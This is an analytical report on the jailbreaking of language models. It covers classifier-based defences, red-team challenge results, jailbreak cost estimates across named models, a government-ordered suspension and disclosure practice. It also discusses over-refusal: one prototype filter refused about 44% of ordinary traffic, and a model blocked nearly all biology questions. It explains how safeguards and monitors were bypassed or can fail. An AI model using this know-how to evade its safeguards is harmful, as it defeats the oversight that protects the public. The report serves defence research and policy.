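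Success on a simplified problem may not carry over to the real one, as its proponents acknowledge. Image classifiers that resisted tiny pixel changes could still fail when someone altered the colours. Real attackers also face filters and monitors, not just a single model. But the simplified problem would still show whether attacks are improving, and researchers need better attacks to test defences properly.

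Schwinn and colleagues also expected that few outsiders would retest defences for language models, because retesting takes so much computing power and effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* reported such retests later the same year, so they were too pessimistic about whether anyone would do it. But much of the paper's team worked at the companies with the most computing power, which fits Schwinn and colleagues' reasoning.

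"Not making any progress" is too strong if it refers to everything that matters for security. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. *SoK* reports results that fit this distinction. Across 13 attacks, the average success rate was 59.2% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, and 16.8% against OpenAI's later o1-mini. The most successful attack on each model still worked 95.0% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 68.5% against o1-mini. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the success rate of the best attack matters more than the average.

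Neither figure measures how long a new jailbreak takes to find, however. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that time rose from ten minutes to over seven hours, which is progress that success rates can miss. Text also gives defenders an advantage they didn't have with pictures, because a filter can check a chatbot's answer for harmful content, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results from such filters, including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Rando and colleagues reply that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test, so their apparent safety may not be real.

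### What fixed tests are still good for

A fixed test can still measure protection against unskilled attackers. Someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet doesn't adapt it to the defence, so a collection of public jailbreaks is a reasonable sample of what such a person will try. If the success rate on that collection falls from 50% to 1%, the developer has made misuse harder for a large group of people. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider filters useful for stopping some unsophisticated attacks. Fixed tests are also easy enough to run on every new version of a model. A model that fails against old public jailbreaks isn't robust, though passing doesn't prove robustness.

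But unskilled attackers also gain new methods. Once an expert publishes or sells a universal jailbreak, beginners can use it until the developer blocks it. A test therefore needs new attacks added regularly to remain a fair sample of what beginners can do, and scores from before and after each addition can't be compared directly.

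## How do the strongest current defences work?

The strongest published defences supplement a model's safety training with classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this approach. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published detailed tests of its classifiers and sells the product they protect.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

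In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. Their rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

Developers use the rules to generate training data. A language model without safety training writes requests in every permitted and forbidden category, along with answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model generates more attacks. The developers then train classifiers on the results, adding ordinary requests so that the classifiers learn not to block them. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples without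 waiting to collect real ones.

The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's text, and the output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it. Users expect to see an answer appear word by word, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a threshold. Training minimises

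loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ cross-entropy(y, p_t)

where the sum runs over every position t in the answer. The label y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. The cross-entropy is large when p_t is far from y. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, which helps it generalise. Since the software can't take back a decision to stop, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace p_t during training with the highest estimate so far. One false alarm early in a harmless answer then counts against the classifier at every later position, just as it would spoil the rest of the answer for a user.

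### From the prototype to a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. The most successful person got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports. Several of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the automated grading more than in the classifiers, so their scores probably overstate how useful the answers were.

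If each step of a ten-step project independently has a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer, the chance that every step gets one is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that the classifiers could make long projects far harder for novices, though an expert could fill many of the gaps.

The apparent universal jailbreak in one report came from an ordinary software bug. The system continued to send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer, which would have happened even with a perfect classifier.

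The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version to block chemical weapons content, with smaller classifiers and many more rules about what was permitted. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with safety training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

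Some of these automated attacks were designed to get around classifiers, but nobody was adjusting them after each failure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, describes a public challenge in February 2025 in which people could make such adjustments. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used what Anthropic considered a borderline case of one. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

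The challenge showed that a skilled person could find a universal jailbreak within a week. Two conditions made the search easier than it would be for a criminal. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have retrained them in response to the attacks as they arrived. But a well-funded group would have more than a week and could spend far more than the prize money.

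### A cheap detector and a stronger classifier

Later red-teaming of the two-classifier design found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the weakness to the fact that the output classifier saw only the answer, which can look harmless without the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer along with the preceding conversation. The rate of serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the usual detail, fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair.

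They made up the cost by checking most conversations with something much simpler. A linear probe is a detector that multiplies the numbers in a model's internal activity by learned weights and adds them up:

score = w · a + b

Here *a* is the model's internal activity, *w* the probe's weights and *b* a constant. The model computes *a* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion, or over 20,000 times as many.

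The software smooths the score over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word can't block an answer. If the smoothed score is too high, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and the software combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A high probe score triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The full system adds roughly 1% to the model's computation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

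Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The lack of a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence that the system is harder to break than the old design, which had four in 695,000 queries. If the two were equally easy to break, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.14 universal jailbreaks on average, and none with probability e^(−1.14), or about 32%. The count of serious vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence. The old design had 13, so at the same rate 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. Both calculations crudely treat every query as an equally good, independent attempt. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version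 without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The improvement in over-refusal needs a similar correction. Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison, so most of the drop probably came from better calibration and training data rather than the new architecture. The new architecture did clearly reduce computation, to about 3.5% of what the old pair of safeguards needed.

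Attacks that get past classifiers can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions while using two attacks of a kind that the first design had struggled with. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49.0% with the other. An attacker who has to accept such losses gets much less from the model. But the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces performance even less.

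### When layers fail together

Suppose a system has three layers of defence and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. Even a small overlap matters. Suppose 1% of attacks get past every layer because of a weakness they share, and each layer's other errors are independent. Each layer still misses 10% in total, but about 1.1% of attacks now get through, which is eleven times the figure for fully independent errors. An adaptive attacker will also look for that shared weakness, so the share of old attacks that succeed may greatly understate the danger.

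Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer adds, using a random tenth of the prompts from their prototype's red-teaming:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave the forbidden help only 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to avoid the classifiers. Safety training stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped six-sevenths of the remainder, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what was left, so the layers evidently didn't all fail on the same prompts.

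Classifiers trained on the same data from similar language models are likely to make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming and found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the second classifier used far more compute than the probe. This is good evidence that reading a model's internal activity adds something that another filter on the text would not. However, the attacks came from people trying to beat other systems. Anthropic says that internal activity is much harder to manipulate than an answer, but the red-teaming of the whole system can't show how much of its strength came from the probe.

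### Defences inside the model

Some researchers have tried to use internal activity to change the model itself. Circuit Breakers, proposed by Zou and colleagues in 2024, trains the model so that its internal activity is diverted when it starts to produce harmful text but stays the same on harmless text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the internal activity during training and teaches the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Both methods target the harmful computation rather than particular wording, so in principle they should also work against unfamiliar jailbreaks. In practice, Circuit Breakers failed on every request when Nasr and colleagues attacked it adaptively. A model trained this way may still be useful as one layer of defence, but it is not reliable enough to be the only one.

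Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can read those steps too. A model may have to work out what a disguised request means before carrying it out, and its written reasoning can then reveal a purpose that is hard to see in the request or the answer. But the reasoning doesn't always include what determined the answer, which is one reason Korbak and colleagues called this kind of monitoring a "fragile opportunity" in 2025.

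### A hundred harmful requests in a hundred million

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks are harmless. If a service gets 100 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% blocks about 100,000 harmless requests. If it also catches 95 of the harmful ones, only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful.

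A low average rate of false alarms can hide a high rate in one subject. Suppose a classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and all the blocked ones are about biology. If biology makes up 1% of harmless requests, the classifier blocks 10% of harmless biology questions. The company can truthfully report a rate of 0.1% while its product is close to useless for a virologist.

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms than this for Claude Fable 5. It released the model in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. In August, after consulting outside experts, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the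 change cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

When Fable 5 blocks a request, the software sends it to a less capable model, which usually answers it. An honest user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the company can block more borderline requests. This works only while the weaker model adds little to what an attacker could already do.

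Fable 5's computer-security safeguards show how well a wide margin can work. In Anthropic's own tests, as SC Media reported, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could back up and try again whenever the safeguards stopped it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. A public bounty programme of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one.

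### Bans and patches

Classifiers judge one exchange at a time, but an attacker who is still searching for a jailbreak will usually trigger them repeatedly. Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm. Suppose an honest user sends 600 requests a month, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of five or more false alarms that month is about 0.04%. Someone who tries jailbreaks all day will set off more than five alarms within hours.

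Even so, automatic bans would hurt innocent people. If the service's 100 million daily requests come from five million such users, about 2,000 of them will set off at least five false alarms each month by chance. The virologist whose harmless questions set off the classifier 10% of the time will set off about 60. A company therefore has to look at what a flagged user was asking before it acts. After its public challenge, Anthropic proposed investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. But a banned attacker can open another account, and an attacker who has bought a working jailbreak may never trigger an alarm.

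Rapid patching limits how long a known jailbreak remains useful. Within three weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier ready against the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026. The company said at the time that it was creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it would start deploying countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. But it can only patch jailbreaks it learns about, and attackers have good reason to keep effective ones secret. Some patches are also hard to make. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to fix.

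### Different safeguards for different users

A classifier cannot determine from a request alone whether the sender is authorised to break into the system named. Anthropic therefore sorts security work into four categories. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. It calls developing exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, "high-risk dual use", because professional testers do it every day with their clients' permission. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk, and routine work such as fixing known flaws is benign. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories, as well as a large part of the low-risk category as a safety margin.

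Developers can instead vet users and loosen safeguards only for those they approve. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. Security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the version released in November 2026. The life-sciences programme loosens only the biology safeguards. OpenAI also limits unrestricted use of its models for computer security to vetted researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

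Vetting makes strict public filters less of a burden, because some of the people they would block can get vetted access instead. It also allows the filters to make finer distinctions over time. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, is allowed to look for software flaws but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that this and other changes will reduce interruptions per session by about 60% for programmers using Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

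Vetting can't stop a trusted employee from misusing access or a thief from stealing it, so Anthropic also monitors vetted customers. By default, it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for this purpose. Many businesses dislike handing over their data, and Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage. By default, the customer's staff then do any human review. This should work well against a rogue employee but less well against a dishonest company. Vetting can also exclude honest people, such as a student, a hobbyist or a scientist in a country the programme doesn't yet cover, who may be unable to prove that they have a good reason to ask.

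### Leaving the knowledge out

All these measures try to control access to knowledge the model already has. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbreak can extract less. This is especially attractive for models with published weights, which no classifier or ban can protect.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on biological threats. The researchers used a list of terms to flag potentially dangerous documents, and a trained classifier to decide which of those to drop. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models trained on filtered data lacked much of the knowledge that the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous expertise, but did no worse on unrelated tests.

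O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on text related to biological threats. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training after 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens, a few thousand books' worth. Earlier protections, which developers had added after the main training, had mostly failed within a few dozen updates. Qi and colleagues needed only six updates to undo the safety training of a small Llama model. The difference makes sense because those six updates only had to stop the model from refusing to use information it already had, whereas further training has to teach a filtered model the subject.

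A filtered model can still use dangerous information it finds in a prompt or through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right scientific papers can get its help understanding them, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences. The developer also has to decide what to filter out before an expensive training run, and can't correct a mistake as quickly as Anthropic rewrote its biology rules. The experiments used small models, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

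Filtering training data suits subjects in which the danger lies in specialised facts. It's much less promising for computer security, because the ability to find a flaw in a program comes largely from understanding programs. A developer who removed enough text to prevent that would have a model that couldn't write good code. In biology, filtering affects every user, since a model that never learned virology can't help a vaccine researcher, even one whose identity the company has carefully checked.

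## How much does it cost to jailbreak a model in 2026, and how much is enough?

A company's own red-teaming can show whether its safeguards have improved, but it gives outsiders no good way to compare them with a competitor's. Independent testers now make such comparisons by measuring how many hours of expert work or dollars a jailbreak takes, and they find very large differences between models.

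### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023, and its red team has jailbroken every model it tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the jailbreaks were universal, and the answers they produced were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

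The time needed for a jailbreak varied far more than the outcome. The 10 minutes and seven hours Davies reported differ roughly 40-fold. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the team had to invent a new jailbreak for the stronger model. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects. AISI's team often found jailbreaks much faster in other subjects, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. Expert hours are also a poorer guide to cost when software can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI researchers published an automated attack that worked against some of the best-defended systems.

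### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models. They built software that combines known techniques into complete attacks, then drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Attacks that worked on at least half of a domain's requests went on to a larger test. Those that passed were tried on the full set of 72 requests, where they had to reach the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

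| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An expert would spend much less per jailbreak. Of the 500 attacks the red-teamer chose, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so someone with similar experience might need only two or three attempts.

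The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool are universal. An attacker drawing from that pool would have to try at least 333 on average, and Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into dollars. If they had tried ten times as many attacks without success, the limit would have been about ten times higher. The true cost of breaking Fable 5 in this way could be $15,000 or $15 million, and someone with a better method than random combination might pay much less.

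None of the random attacks was a universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, even the weaker ones. In the other domains, the estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. A stricter estimate in the full report is $206, because it discounts near-identical jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that one is reliable. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came next.

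### What the prices leave out

These prices cover only what the companies charge for queries, not the work of building FAR.AI's software, which an ordinary criminal doesn't have, or the cost of replacing banned accounts. Someone trying random attacks on Grok 4.5 would need about 16 to find a universal jailbreak. If each attack began with the same 40 requests that FAR.AI used, that person would send over 600 harmful requests. A company that watched for this pattern could close the account long before then, so good monitoring might raise the real price far above $58.

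Other omissions make the models look safer than they are. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they say cost more but work particularly well against the best-defended models. Five days after the leaderboard appeared, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI chief executive Gleave (2026), mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, but didn't say how much it had cost to find.

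In a sample that people checked, the automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, so FAR.AI probably found more jailbreaks than it reported. But neither the judges nor the people verified that the answers were correct, so detailed instructions that wouldn't work could still count as a success.

A model's settings can change the result too. FAR.AI mostly ran the models at high reasoning levels, where they think longer before answering, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. Cisco, which sells security products, found that the attack success rate for an earlier Grok model was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on. Customers who choose a faster, cheaper setting may get less protection than the leaderboard suggests.

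Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That's a fair objection to counting jailbreaks, especially as FAR.AI didn't measure how much the answers would help an attacker. But all the requests concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and each jailbreak had to work on most of the requests in a domain. A company would need to show that the answers were useless before dismissing 249 such jailbreaks as minor.

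Later tests also found large differences between models. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own security ranking. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported in November that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 tries on the Google model and about 50 on OpenAI's. These figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because a single success is much less than a universal jailbreak.

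Cisco's results for 15 models show that resistance to jailbreaks varies widely. Attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. News reports often reduce such results to the finding that every model failed, but that shows only that jailbreaks exist, which nobody disputes. For example, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers had extracted information on biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns.

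### Can the weaker models catch up?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that developers could close every gap it found with existing defences. FAR.AI recommends filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of a model's reasoning and internal activity. The evidence for the claim is fairly good, since Anthropic and OpenAI already sell models protected by layers of this kind, and those models withstood all 1,500 attacks.

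AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them, and Grok's history supports this. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. This is what one would expect if SpaceXAI had strengthened its defences against biological misuse and neglected the rest.

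Gleave has become more optimistic. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was "fairly bearish" about defences against misuse until recently.

Catching up would still take time and have drawbacks for users. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. Their leaderboard ranks models by the attacks they resist, without accounting for the harmless requests they block. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, the model still refused almost all biology questions, so its result in that domain was partly due to over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index includes common jailbreaks, so a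 high score doesn't show that a model would resist a new one.

The claim also covers only known attacks. If Grok and Gemini matched Fable 5, a beginner with public jailbreaks would find them much harder to misuse, but AISI's record suggests that an expert team would still get through. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards reflects this limit by calling for reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the attacks it lists reliably produces help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails has weaknesses better engineering could have prevented, but one that passes may still be insecure.

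A minimum standard doesn't determine how much protection is enough. The US government took a position on that question a month before the leaderboard appeared.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control from the Department of Commerce, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the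 law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The order implies that if someone knows a way past the safeguards of a model this capable, the developer has to fix it or withdraw the model.

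There is a sensible argument for that position. Once one group has shown that a bypass can be found, the next attacker only has to copy it. If the model can do things that no other public model can, even a short delay in acting could let attackers cause harm they couldn't cause before, so a government that waits for evidence of harm may act too late.

But the argument is much weaker if, as Anthropic claimed in this case, the bypass gives attackers nothing new. The company also said that thousands of hours of testing before the launch, some by the US government and AISI, had found no universal jailbreak, though it expected someone to find one eventually. It said that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical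 facts.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but AISI's results support its main point, because every system AISI tested would have failed a rule that no model may have a known jailbreak.

The government lifted the controls after 18 days, although Anthropic's new classifier wouldn't satisfy a literal ban on known bypasses. The classifier blocks the demonstrated technique over 99% of the time. If the technique still worked 1% of the time and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, but the classifier would flag about 99 of them. Whatever its reasons, the government allowed the model back once the known bypass was unreliable and risky to use, though not necessarily impossible.

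### What should count as enough?

The simplest standard would forbid companies from offering a model while anyone knows how to bypass its safeguards. Probably no leading model could meet this standard for long. It would also punish the companies that look hardest for weaknesses. A developer that paid for thousands of hours of red-teaming might have to withdraw its model, while one that never looked could keep selling. The standard would also treat harmless findings the same as dangerous ones.

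A ban on models with a known universal jailbreak would focus on attacks that can support a whole harmful project. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had no known universal jailbreak on the day of the directive. AISI's record suggests that few models could still meet that standard after enough expert testing. The rule also needs a cut-off for what counts as universal, and FAR.AI's 75% is somewhat arbitrary, since a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests would be nearly as useful to a patient attacker. A narrow jailbreak can also be serious if the one task it unlocks is dangerous enough, such as finding an unknown flaw in software that most banks use.

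The third option is to require that a jailbreak cost more than likely attackers can pay. This fits the purpose of jailbreak prevention best, but the price of finding a jailbreak isn't the price of using it. If a jailbreak costs C to find and serves n harmful projects before the developer blocks it, the cost per project is

C / n

A jailbreak that costs $14,200 to find and serves one project is expensive for most individuals. If its finder sells it to 100 people, each has to pay only $142 to cover the cost. If the model's developer detects and blocks it after three sales, each buyer has to pay about $4,700. Rapid detection can therefore protect the public as much as a stronger classifier can, and a cost standard should account for both.

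The threshold also depends on the attacker. A price of $14,200 would stop most people who act alone and on impulse. It would hardly deter a ransomware gang that expects to extort a million dollars, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. The sum is trivial for an intelligence service. A developer should decide which of these attackers to stop based on how much the model would help each one. A novice might gain a great deal from a chatbot's advice on chemical weapons, while an intelligence service's experts may gain little.

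No test can prove that a model is robust, so testing can show that a model fails a cost standard but not that it meets one. A regulator could instead require that a model withstand a fixed amount of testing, such as 1,000 hours by an outside team, and repeat the test as attacks improve. This would at least give companies a target they could meet.

Under any of these rules, someone has to judge how serious a given jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on the scores security experts give to software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Such a scale could help a government reserve suspension for severe jailbreaks and allow time to fix minor ones.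 But a company that faces suspension has a strong reason to rate a jailbreak as minor, so outsiders would have to do the grading or at least be able to check it.

### The weakest available model

Even a well-chosen standard does little if it applies to only one company. An attacker can choose the cheapest model that is able to do the job:

price of a capability = min C_i, over every model i that has the capability

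Suppose the leading model costs $14,200 to jailbreak, a slightly less capable rival costs $278, and a still less capable model is free to download and has no working safeguards. An attacker would pay almost nothing for tasks the free model can do, $278 for tasks that need the rival, and $14,200 only for tasks that neither can do. If the leading developer made its model ten times harder to break, it would raise the price of only those last tasks.

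Researchers at the University of Cambridge found evidence that members of the terrorist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the group trains its members in jailbreaking. The members clearly know of other models to try when one refuses, though this doesn't prove that they switch.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who tries one model after another may give up or attract attention before finding one that helps. Strong safeguards on the most popular chatbots will therefore stop some careless or impulsive people even when a weaker model exists.

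Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cost the least to jailbreak because users can cheaply remove the safeguards. AISI notes that developers can't patch downloaded copies, and considers it unclear how well filtering the training data works in practice.

AISI cites outside estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to eight months. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that China had embraced open-weight models, which researchers say is helping it catch up with the United States. F5 found that open models were catching up with closed ones in capability but not in security.

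A leading developer's safeguards can therefore control access to a new capability for some months, but probably not permanently. AISI calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" because it gives defenders time to prepare before the capability becomes cheap and widely available. For example, software companies could use a new model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally good one. The buffer helps only if defenders use it, and it gets shorter as open models catch up.

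Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that its safeguards reduced the risk to about the level of models already on the market. That comparison is reasonable for one company, because blocking help that is available elsewhere achieves little. But if every developer compares itself with the weakest competitor, none has a reason to improve. A common minimum standard would deal with this problem for companies that governments can regulate, but it would do much less about models that people have already downloaded.

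### Who learns about a jailbreak?

Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so reporting one to a single developer can leave the others exposed. Outside researchers often can't report a jailbreak to even one developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says that such problems need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, and it relies on feedback tools in its products. Users can flag a harmful answer with these tools but can't describe the jailbreak that produced it.

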